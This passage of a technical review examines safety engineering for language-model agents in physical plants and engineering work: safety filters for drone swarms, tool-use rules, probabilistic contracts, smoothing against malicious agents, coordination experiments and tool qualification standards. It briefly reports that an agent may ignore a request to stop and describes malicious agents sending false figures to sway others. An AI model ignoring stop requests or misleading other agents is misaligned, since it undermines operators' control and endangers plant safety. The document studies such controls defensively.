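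The proof requires every robot to follow the scheme. In the main experiment, the minimum separation was 2 units, the maximum braking rate was 5 and the top speed was 2.5. Two robots meeting head-on at full speed need 1.25 units to stop, so they must start braking when they are 3.25 units apart. If only one of them brakes, they need 2.5 units, and the gap shrinks to 0.75.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 robots that moved as a flock under simple rules. Without the filter, robots repeatedly came too close to each other before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the filter, they kept their distance and settled after about 18 seconds, and the backup was in control only 2.47 per cent of the time. These figures come from one starting position, and each simulated robot had its neighbours' exact positions and speeds. The safety proof covers any recoverable starting position, but it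 also assumes exact measurements.

### Language models that direct drones

The advanced controller in such a scheme can be a language model. In *SwarmGPT*, Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 design drone shows set to music. The model either gave coordinates for each drone at each beat or chose from 12 prepared movements, such as a spiral or a wave. A filter then looked for smooth paths that matched the design as closely as possible while staying within limits on speed, thrust and separation. It solved a separate problem for each drone, using the paths it had just predicted for the neighbours, and repeated this eight times a second.

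The team simulated up to 200 drones and flew up to 20. Without the filter, the model's designs would have caused collisions. With 20 drones, the filter moved the paths by 8.49 cm on average when the model used prepared movements and by 23.02 cm when it gave coordinates. The filter therefore changes a plan much less when the plan is nearly feasible. If a plan is too far from feasible, the filter may not find a solution, for example when the model sends two drones to the same point on the same beat. For the real flights, the team calculated all paths beforehand, partly to make sure that the filter had found a solution. A show can be cancelled if the filter finds no solution, but a drone already in the air needs a backup that always works.

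Shibu, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *SkySim*, tested a faster filter in simulation. Gemini 3.5 Pro turned a request such as "form a circle" into target positions, which took 34 to 50 seconds on average and sometimes more than 100. Meanwhile, a filter running 20 times a second pushed apart any drones less than 0.8 metres from each other. Groups of up to 30 drones completed their formations without a collision, although the distance between drones fell below 0.8 metres at times.

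The simulated drones got past one another, but this filter's published equations don't guarantee that drones always will. A drone's pull towards its target grows with distance, so a target three metres away produces a pull of 3 m/s before the speed limit applies. The push from a neighbour never exceeds 1.6 m/s. Two drones that meet exactly head-on, each with three metres to go, would therefore keep moving towards each other. Shibu and colleagues also acknowledge that real sensors would add noise, and that drones can get stuck where the push and pull balance.

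Other designs combine a language model with predictive control, which plans the next few seconds within fixed limits, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes driving systems in which the language model adjusts the predictive controller's settings but never steers. In *UAVGENT*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) put a language-model supervisor above drone controllers that use only local measurements. They proved a bound on how far the drones stray from their targets under limited disturbances and sudden changes by the model. The proof does not cover whether the targets are well chosen.

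According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, combining a language model with a certified filter is the only pattern that gives groups of agents in physical systems a real safety guarantee today. The survey summarizes the pattern as "the filter owns safety, the LLM only proposes". It is right about the pattern, because a hard limit works without a bound on the language model's errors, and nobody can yet establish such a bound in general. But the survey gives SwarmGPT and SkySim as examples, and the evidence for both comes mainly from simulations and demonstrations. A filter like that of Mehmood and colleagues, with a language model in place of the flocking rules, would come closer to providing a real guarantee.

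### The price of a filter

A filter must allow for the worst case at every moment, so most of its interventions prove unnecessary. If the pressure in the vessel rises at its usual 0.02 bar per second, the valve could start closing at 11.8 bar and still be in time. Operators who complained about trips at 11.0 bar will object even more to trips at 10.8 bar. Improving the plant can help, since a valve that closes in two seconds would let the filter intervene as late as 11.4 bar, which no improvement in the agents could justify.

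A filter also cannot make the agents finish their work. When Shibu and colleagues ordered ten drones to the same point, the filter kept them apart, so they could not all arrive. Similarly, the pressure filter does not detect when the agents ruin a batch at a safe 9 bar. Closing the feed is a valid backup only if nothing else depends on the feed. If the feed also cools a reactor downstream, the recoverable region has to include the reactor's temperature.

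### Limits on the use of tools

Many rules for agents concern data and approvals rather than pressure or distance, and no equation describes their recoverable region. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive such rules in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method that looks for hazards in the interactions between components. The analyst lists the people affected, what each values and how they could lose it. The analyst then finds the behaviour that would cause the loss and writes a rule against it.

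In their example, a user gives a calendar agent a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. Each tool works correctly, but combining them causes harm. The rule forbids sending an event's details to anyone who is not attending it. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against four lists: data flows and sequences that are forbidden, those that are required, those that need no approval, and those that a person must confirm. Concordat offers tools according to the stage of a protocol, while these rules can also depend on where the data came from.

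For the change to the first vessel's shut-off setting, one forbidden flow might be using an unverified closing time to calculate the new setting. A required sequence might be following every correction to the valve record with a new hazard analysis, although the software can't make the agent produce one.

These rules involve no probability. Doshi and colleagues described the tools and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This result may not hold if a leak needs a longer sequence, if the analyst overlooked a hazard, or if a label is wrong. For example, if somebody marks the outdated data sheet as "verified", the rules let its one-second closing time through. The enforcement software was still a plan, so there are no figures for how agents perform under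 it.

### Probabilistic contracts

The proof for the vessel has the form "if the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second and the valve closes within five seconds, the pressure stays within 12 bar". Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses such contracts to combine several controllers, each with its own backup.

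Contracts can also be probabilistic. If the pump respects its maximum rate in 99.9 per cent of runs and the valve closes in time in 99.5 per cent, at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 per cent of runs violate at least one of these assumptions. If all the other assumptions hold, the pressure stays within the limit in at least 99.4 per cent of runs, whether or not the two failures have a common cause.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms and offer water without disturbing anyone's rest. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and house rules before the robot moves. Another uses sensor data to check that the robot is certified for the current situation, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure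 is under way. A third limits speed and force as the robot moves, and can use a barrier function to do this.

With illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, all three layers succeed with a probability of at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

If the second rate drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two rates to 0.99 lifts it only to 0.73. A higher figure is possible if each layer's rate counts only the runs that passed the earlier layers. These rates can be multiplied together, so illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 give 0.857.

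The paper also gives a formula that adds back the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. This formula should not go into a safety case, because it counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. The paper presents the result, 0.830, as a lower bound, but the exact probability for the same rates is 0.826.

The probability is over runs, which vary in the request, the plan the model produces and the situation the robot meets. Like any bound based on test runs, this one fails when future runs stop resembling the measured ones, for instance after a change in the building. The rates are also hard to measure, because the steps within a run depend on each other and standard formulas assume independent samples. Layers that share a language model may fail together, but the 0.77 bound still holds. It becomes too pessimistic, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs in total.

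The architecture covers only one agent. Bensalem and colleagues consider support for several agents the most important extension, because one agent's message can mislead another without containing a forbidden instruction. They suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. It would catch an agent that invents an instruction, but probably not one that mistakenly passes on an outdated closing time.

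### Randomized smoothing of group decisions

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) aims to limit how much false information from one agent can change another's decision. Suppose an agent must choose between "reduce the feed" and "keep the feed" based on the pressures other agents report. The software asks the model the question many times, adding small random errors to the reported figures each time, and counts the answers.

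If the errors have standard deviation σ, the most common decision has a probability of at least *p*_A, and the runner-up has at most *p*_B, then the most common decision remains so for any change in the figures smaller than

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.2 bar and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.26 bar. This radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the figures. The guarantee therefore covers an error of 0.2 bar in one report, but not in two, because the combined error is then 0.28 bar.

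The probability is over the added noise and the model's own randomness. It does not measure how often agents send false figures or how often the decision is right. The software also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. If 90 of 100 answers agree, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.84, which reduces the radius to about 0.2 bar. In addition, the theorem applies to the most common decision, but the agents act on a trimmed average of the answers, which can differ from it.

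Hu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in a ring, each running the now very old GPT-3.5-Turbo and holding a number between 0 and 1. Malicious agents shifted the others' final numbers by an average of 0.1251 compared with a run without attackers, and smoothing cut this to 0.0129. The test measured how stable the group's decision was, not whether it was correct.

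## Which tasks suit which form of coordination

A safety filter limits what agents can do to a plant, but a designer still has to decide how the agents divide the work. Organisation theorists studied this decision in companies and public agencies decades before language models existed. They concluded that the best form of coordination depends on how uncertain and interdependent the tasks are. Three recent experiments with language-model agents test parts of this conclusion.

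### Rules, plans and mutual adjustment

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence and matched each to a form of coordination. Under pooled dependence, units contribute to a common result without needing each other's work, as bank branches do, and standard rules are enough. Under sequential dependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as on an assembly line, and somebody has to plan the order and timing. Under reciprocal dependence, each unit's output affects the other's, so they have to adjust to each other as the work goes on. Rules need the least communication and mutual adjustment needs the most, so an organisation saves effort by using the simplest form that fits.

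Agents working on the pressure vessel can face all three. If the operators wanted the closing times of sixty valves, sixty agents could each look up one valve and fill in a copy of the same form. The steps from requirement to hazard analysis to code form a sequence. But the hazard analysis and the shut-off setting depend on each other, because the setting determines the peak pressure and the peak pressure determines which settings are acceptable.

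*Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) examined how 197 work units of an American employment agency coordinated. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules and supervisors and more on meetings and direct contact between colleagues. Daft and Lengel (1986) note in their review of such studies that communication also increased with dependence. *A Task Contingent Model of Work-Unit Structure* (Van de Ven and Delbecq, 1974) had earlier used the difficulty and variability of tasks to derive three types of unit, ranging from one that follows set procedures to one that works as a group. This research describes how units coordinated, so it is weaker evidence that units whose form of coordination matched their tasks did better work.

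*Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* applies the same approach to design and manufacturing departments. It defines the most efficient coordination mechanism as the one that uses the fewest resources while still dealing with the uncertainty, and it considers each phase of a project separately. On this view, the four agents could talk freely while nobody knows why the shut-off keeps tripping, and follow a fixed order once they have settled on a change.

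### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have conflicting needs that no organisation can meet. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that people have no time to discuss a fault before it spreads. Such a system needs central control, with prepared responses and prompt obedience. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, so the people closest to the trouble need the freedom to investigate and depart from the procedure.

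A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can run themselves. Perrow classed nuclear power stations and chemical plants as both complex and tightly coupled. He concluded that they need central and local control at the same time, that these demands are incompatible, and that serious accidents are therefore rare but inevitable.

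Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that ran such systems with few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy for routine matters, but during flight operations authority moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered round a controller whose screen was getting busy and watched for conflicts, which nobody was there to do for the controller at Überlingen. In foreseeable emergencies, these organisations switched to rehearsed roles.

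If they are right, Perrow's contradiction arises only in an organisation that keeps the same structure at all times. Critics answer that the researchers chose organisations with good records, and that those records may owe something to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the handling of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of near-accidents despite an apparently excellent record. The organisations in the Berkeley studies also had spare staff and years of shared training, which most plants do not.

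For software agents, the difficult part is recognising who has the expertise. A designer can spare them this by writing the transfers of authority in advance. For example, the agent with the most recent measurement could set the valve's closing time, and any agent could stop the change, but only the engineer could approve it. A right to stop carries little risk on the pressure vessel because the old setting of 11.0 bar is safe. It is riskier where stopping is itself dangerous, such as on a carrier with aircraft running low on fuel. Ordinary code also has to enforce the stop because, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found, an agent may ignore a request to stop.

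### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Separate agents:** three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Central control:** an orchestrator assigns work to three agents, checks their results and combines them.
- **Debate:** three agents of equal rank discuss the task for three rounds.
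- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to each other.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in every arrangement on six sets of tasks, except that one model was no longer available for two of the sets. This left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

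| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Central control, +80.8% | Separate agents, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Debate, +9.2% | Separate agents, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Debate, +5.6% | Separate agents, −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Separate agents, −14.9% |
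| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Separate agents, +1.7% | Central control, −19.2% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Separate agents, −70.0% |

The percentages for teams are relative, so +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On average overall, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. The two sets of programming tasks had only 20 tasks per combination, so the success rate of any one combination in those sets is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

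Financial analysis divides easily into tasks that can be done in parallel. One agent could follow the news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less material.

The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, in which the agent makes an object from the materials it has. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. Under central control, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked materials that all of them could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Their messages used up steps that the team needed for the task. Central control cut success by 50.3 per cent, and using separate agents cut it by 70.0 per cent.

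Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also make it harsher than some real decisions. A plant operator might gladly pay for four agents with a full budget each. Conversation becomes expensive quickly, though. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n*:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and, if the trend continues, 157 for ten. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average.

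### What "error amplification" means

Kim and colleagues also report an error amplification factor for each arrangement, which estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce during a run. The factor is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for central control, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for debate and 17.2 for separate agents. It does not measure wrong answers, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean that separate agents give 17 times as many of them.

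A second measure compares failed tasks directly:

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent)

Here *E* is the share of tasks that fail. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, separate agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18.

The figure of 17.2 is also hard to interpret. Separate agents exchange no messages, and the paper's own error classification includes no coordination failures for them. After controlling for the other measurements, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the factor and success. A safety case should therefore not multiply an error rate by 17.2 or 4.4.

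The breakdown by type of error is better evidence that checking helps. Agents failed to use a fact established earlier at a rate of 24.1 per cent when they worked separately, 11.2 per cent in debate and 8.3 per cent under central control. Adding more channels brought no further improvement. Misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent in the hybrid and 1.8 per cent under central control.

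### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement. They judged it by how much of the variation it explains:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the actual success rate, *ŷ* the predicted one and *ȳ* the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On combinations held back from the fitting, the equation scored 0.373, so it left most of the variation unexplained. A much simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, scored 0.360, so the measurements of coordination improved the predictions very little.

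The full equation did better at ranking. It picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. But these combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, and Kim and colleagues had trouble predicting success rates on a set they had not used to fit the equation.

Kim and colleagues' main practical rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The statistical support for this rule is weaker than the paper suggests. Because results on the same set of tasks resemble each other, they repeated their significance tests with results clustered by task set. The rule is represented by single-agent success multiplied by the number of agents, and this term then had a *p*-value of 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The term for single-agent success alone remained significant,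 but it mainly reflects that teams do better on tasks that are also easier for single agents. The rule fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in programming, but in office work debate helped even though single agents already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. Their general findings held in 11 of 15 checks. For all three models, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best, with 56 per cent success. The hybrid achieved 39 to 44 per cent, while the best teams, which used central control or debate, reached 48 to 50 per cent. With both Gemini models, even separate agents did better than one agent. Much stronger models have appeared since.

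Outside researchers have only begun to test these findings. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that such principles come from tests without a user, and concludes that designers should have to show that a team of agents works better with users than one agent does. This matters for a plant, where operators change things while the agents work. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, uses what each agent can observe to derive a penalty for sequential tasks and a gain for parallel ones. The theorems broadly agree with published results, but those results were already known, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

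### A fixed sequence against a hierarchy

None of the teams in that experiment followed a fixed sequence. Agha and Miqdad (2026) tested one alongside a hierarchy and a single agent in *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests for 30 short but intricate programs and ran each arrangement three times. In the sequence, a planner passed its plan to a coder, which passed the tests to a tester. In the hierarchy, a supervisor gave work to an analyst and a writer. All arrangements, including the single agent, could retry up to three times.

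| Arrangement | Successful runs | Problems with the same outcome in all three runs | Median time | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 83 of 90 (92.2%) | 25 of 30 | 42 seconds | $0.089 |
| One agent | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | 20 of 30 | 35 seconds | $0.083 |
| Hierarchy | 49 of 90 (54.4%) | 14 of 30 | 142 seconds | $0.308 |

Total scores hide much of the variation between runs. The hierarchy's outcome changed from run to run on 16 of its 30 problems, yet its overall success rate stayed between 50 and 57 per cent, a narrower range than the sequence's (87 to 97 per cent) or the single agent's (77 to 90 per cent). An engineer who saw only the totals could take the hierarchy for the most predictable arrangement.

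The sequence was more consistent largely because it succeeded more often. If all problems were equally hard and the runs were independent, these success rates alone would give the same outcome in all three runs on 78 per cent of problems for the sequence, 54 per cent for the single agent and 26 per cent for the hierarchy. The actual figures were 83, 67 and 47 per cent. Timing also varied least for the sequence, with a standard deviation of about 17 seconds, compared with 25 for the single agent and 58 for the hierarchy.

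Agha and Miqdad read a sample of the records to find out why. In the sequence, the planner almost always wrote down each test's input, expected output and purpose before anybody wrote code, and the coder received all of it. In the hierarchy, the supervisor often failed to pass the analyst's reasoning to the writer.

One problem was to decide whether a string of letters weaves together two others while keeping each in order. The analyst correctly concluded that placing one string after the other counts, but the writer assumed the opposite and wrote faulty tests. The supervisor sent the question back to the analyst three times, and the analyst gave the same correct answer each time. The hierarchy failed after using 43,957 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and it failed on this problem in all three runs. The sequence solved it on the first attempt with 7,733 tokens.

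In the pressure-vessel case, the equivalent would be an orchestrator that repeatedly makes the hazards agent recalculate the peak pressure, while the code agent never receives the valve's two-second closing time.

The thesis used one model, and nobody tuned the prompts for each arrangement. A single instruction to forward the analyst's full answer might have removed much of the hierarchy's disadvantage. The programs were also public exercises that the model had probably seen in training. The sequence's lead over the single agent is less certain than its lead over the hierarchy, because the 90 runs cover only 30 different problems.

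### Waterfall, V-model and Agile

Engineering work often has to return to an earlier step. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways human teams organise software development. In Waterfall, teams go through requirements, design, code and tests once, without returning to an earlier stage. The V-model pairs each stage of development with a stage of testing, for example requirements with acceptance tests. Agile teams repeat the whole cycle in short rounds.

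Agents built 11 small programs, such as Tetris and an expense tracker, under each process with each of four models, for a total of 132 runs. People then tested the results by hand.

| Process | Median share of manual tests failed | Median time | Median number of code smells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | 40% | 450 seconds | 4 |
| V-model | 90% | 226 seconds | 1 |
| Waterfall | 100% | 118 seconds | 2 |

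Agile produced the programs that worked best, but it took almost four times as long as Waterfall and used about twice as many tokens. Its slowest run lasted more than two hours. Its code also had the most "code smells", patterns that suggest code will be hard to maintain, so its lead in quality depends on the measure.

The statistical evidence for Agile's lead in quality is thin, and Ha and colleagues themselves call it tentative. The difference in failed tests has a *p*-value of 0.041, but it was one of five measures they tested, and a simple correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01. The models were small or are now old, and even the best process failed 40 per cent of the manual tests in a typical run. No safety-critical project could use such results. An advantage for Agile is still plausible, because agents that never return to earlier work cannot correct it.

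The V-model's poor result matters because safety-critical industries use the model widely. Ha and colleagues' agents probably did poorly because they copied its stages without its feedback. When an acceptance test fails, a human team changes the design, but the agents had little scope to do so.

### Why central control wins in one experiment and loses in another

Central control gave the largest gain on the financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiment but came last on the test-writing tasks in Agha and Miqdad's. The difference is probably mainly due to how much the parts of each task depended on each other. A report on company filings is useful without the reasoning behind it, so an orchestrator can combine three such reports. A test writer needs the analyst's reasoning in detail, and each summary passed between agents can lose some of that detail. In Thompson's terms, the financial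 tasks were close to pooled dependence, while the test-writing tasks were sequential.

The two orchestrators also did different jobs. One compared results from several agents and could detect disagreements. The other mostly relayed work between two agents whose contributions did not overlap, so it had little to compare and added a step where information could get lost.

Agha and Miqdad's hierarchy used almost four times as many tokens as the sequence and still did worse, so a shortage of steps cannot explain its failure. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, gave teams and single agents equal budgets, which puts teams at a disadvantage on tasks that need long reasoning.

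The experiments also agree more than their main findings suggest. Kim and colleagues found that centrally controlled agents did slightly worse than a single agent on software repair. Both results are evidence against adding an orchestrator to programming tasks of this size, though this may not hold for a very large program that divides into separate modules.

A fixed order with a limited number of returns to earlier work fits the results of both Agha and Miqdad's thesis and Ha and colleagues' experiment. The results seem to conflict because a fixed sequence won in the thesis and Waterfall lost in the experiment, but Agha and Miqdad's sequence ran its tests and could retry after a failure, whereas Waterfall went through its stages once. All three of Ha and colleagues' processes were under central control, with a developer agent as orchestrator, so their experiment compares ways of returning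 to earlier work and does not test central control itself.

When agents need the details of each other's work, the orchestrator can decide who acts next while the agents read each other's full output from a shared workspace. The code agent would then see the complete hazard analysis, including the closing time, even if the orchestrator left that time out of its instructions. Neither experiment tested this arrangement.

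### When one agent is better

A single agent keeps everything it has read in one place, so no information is lost between agents. It is the better choice when each step depends closely on the last, the material fits into one model's context, and the agent already succeeds most of the time. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that simple software agents with good tools for searching, editing and running code can rival elaborate teams of agents. As models improve, a single agent will probably be enough for more of today's tasks.

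A small gain in success can justify extra agents. In Agha and Miqdad's thesis, the sequence cost $0.006 more per run than the single agent and failed 11.1 percentage points less often. It therefore saves money if a failure costs more than 0.006 / 0.111 = $0.054. The hierarchy cost more and failed more, so no cost of failure would justify it.

This calculation treats all failures alike, as do the success rates in all three experiments. The rates do not separate failures where an arrangement stops without an answer, which would only delay the pressure-vessel change, from those where it gives a wrong answer that looks right.

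Using several agents can have benefits other than a higher success rate. Separate agents can have separate permissions, so that the one that reads letters from outside the company cannot change the controller program. They can also work from different evidence. Two agents with the same model, documents and permissions offer neither benefit. If the only aim is to check the work, an ordinary program or a person may do it better.

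### Matching a task to a mechanism

Most tasks have features that favour different mechanisms. The pressure-vessel change involves surprises, which favour open conversation, but a wrong setting could injure people, which favours a fixed procedure. The designer can split the task at the point where it starts to affect the plant. Before then, the agents can investigate in whichever way works best. From then on, the designer should follow the strictest requirement, so the new setting needs a fixed approval step and a safety filter, however well the discussion went.

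In the table, "experiment" means that language-model agents did better with the mechanism in a controlled comparison. "Argument" covers reasoning from theory, accidents or human organisations. None of the experiments took place in a working plant.

| Task feature | Suitable mechanism | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can foresee the cases | Fixed protocol, or code that calls models in a set order | Experiment on one type of task (Agha and Miqdad) |
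| New kinds of case keep appearing | Open conversation with a message limit, followed by a fixed approval step | Argument, with support from studies of human work units |
| Somebody must act within seconds | Precomputed rules or a safety filter, with no language model in the loop | Argument; typical runs in Agha and Miqdad's experiment took 35 seconds or more |
| There are minutes or hours to act | Central control by ordinary code, with deadlines and expiry times for data | Argument |
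| The parts do not depend on each other | Agents working in parallel, with an orchestrator that compares their results | Experiment on financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) |
| Each step needs the one before | One agent, or a fixed sequence that passes on the full output | Experiment (Kim and colleagues; Agha and Miqdad) |
| Later results can overturn earlier decisions | Repeated passes, up to a fixed limit | Experiment, but weak (Ha and colleagues) |
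| People can easily undo the action | Agents act first, and people or tests check afterwards | Argument |
| Nobody can undo the action | Approval beforehand, which ordinary code enforces | Argument; designers can prove the order of steps |
| A wrong action costs little | One agent, with more only if they measurably improve results | Experiment on success and cost (Kim and colleagues; Agha and Miqdad) |
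| A wrong action could injure people | Fixed order, checks against different evidence, a right for any agent to stop, and a safety filter | Argument; proofs cover the order and the filter but not the agents' judgement |

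## Evidence and safety standards when agents do engineering work

A fixed approval step protects the vessel only if the engineer has good grounds for signing. She can rely on the agents' record or on checks of the particular change. Safety standards have long dealt with the same choice for compilers, test programs and other software tools.

### What a clean test record supports

The 3/*n* rule for clean test records comes from a short calculation. If the agents' true error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a dangerous error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

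(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails.

Aviation's target requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 10,000 test rigs 34 years of running day and night. Butler and Finelli considered such testing infeasible, and Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. For an observer with no other evidence, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. Anyone who claims that a program meets the target therefore needs evidence about how it works as well as its operating record.

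Engineering work is counted in tasks rather than hours, and a plant that changes 30 shut-off settings a year would need a century to collect 3,000 real cases. Simulated requests are quicker to collect, but each one needs a known correct answer, and they have to resemble the plant's own requests. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) accepts statistical evidence only where the same kind of task keeps recurring, trusted reference answers exist and the AI system's configuration stays fixed.

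Changing the model or rewording the prompt violates the last of these conditions. The old runs may still help a designer choose between two arrangements, but they no longer count towards the 3,000.

A change in the tasks can weaken the evidence as much as a change in the agents. Suppose 5 per cent of the 3,000 clean runs concerned old valves. The overall bound of 0.1 per cent allows an error rate of 2 per cent on old valves and none on the rest, because 5 per cent of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent. If the plant then takes over an older site and half of its requests concern old valves, the overall error rate could be 1 per cent, ten times the bound.

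Fixing the random seed, the number from which software derives its "random" choices, makes a run easier to repeat but no more likely to be right. A hazards agent that trusts an outdated data sheet will report a closing time of one second every time. Running one request 3,000 times with the same seed is therefore closer to making one observation than 3,000. However, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical output across model providers. Their software therefore logs a digital fingerprint of every prompt and response, so an auditor can at least establish what the model received and returned.

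### Errors that no later step catches

Safety standards judge a tool by whether it can introduce an error, or miss one, that no later step will catch, so not every tool has to be perfect. A fault in a compiler can put an error into a correct program, whereas a typing error in a word processor rarely reaches the plant.

In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) summarises the rule, an organisation must qualify a tool before relying on its output without full manual verification. Qualifying a tool means producing the evidence that the standard requires. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and IEC 61508, for industrial control systems, use different classes but draw similar distinctions.

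| Standard | Tool that can introduce an error | Tool that can miss an error | What reduces the demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | Qualification level 1 to 4, with level 1 for the most critical software | Level 4 or 5 | Somebody verifies the output |
| ISO 26262 | Same class for both, "tool impact 2" | Same class for both | Later steps are very likely to detect the error |
| IEC 61508 | Class T3, such as a compiler | Class T2, such as a test tool | The tool can do neither (class T1) |

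Under ISO 26262, developers rate a tool's possible impact and the chance that they would prevent or detect its errors, and combine the two into a tool confidence level. A tool with a possible impact but a high chance of detection gets level 1, which needs no qualification. A medium chance gives level 2, and a low chance gives level 3. Developers may use a good record from earlier projects as evidence, but only for the same version of the tool.

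For the pressure vessel, IEC 61508 is the natural starting point. The code agent resembles a T3 tool because its output runs in the controller. The tests agent resembles a T2 tool because it cannot damage the program but can approve a bad one. The hazards agent also belongs in the assessment, even though it writes no code, because its closing time of one second determines which setting goes into the program. If that figure were wrong, no later step would reveal the error unless somebody checked the maintenance log.

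Qualifying a language model in the ordinary way would be very hard. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, describes what even this conventional tool would need to qualify under DO-330. Its developers would have to document its intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, plan its verification, track and resolve anomalies, and ensure that projects use the qualified version. Each release that changes its capabilities might have to be qualified again, which is awkward for a tool under active development.

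*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes what DO-330 requires after a tool has been qualified. If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment all stay the same, the qualification remains valid. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must analyse the impact and renew any evidence the change affects. The last case could apply without the plant's operators noticing if a provider updates a language model on its own servers.

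Traceability is a deeper obstacle. Under DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must trace every system requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a finding even if it works. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of numerical weights to requirements.

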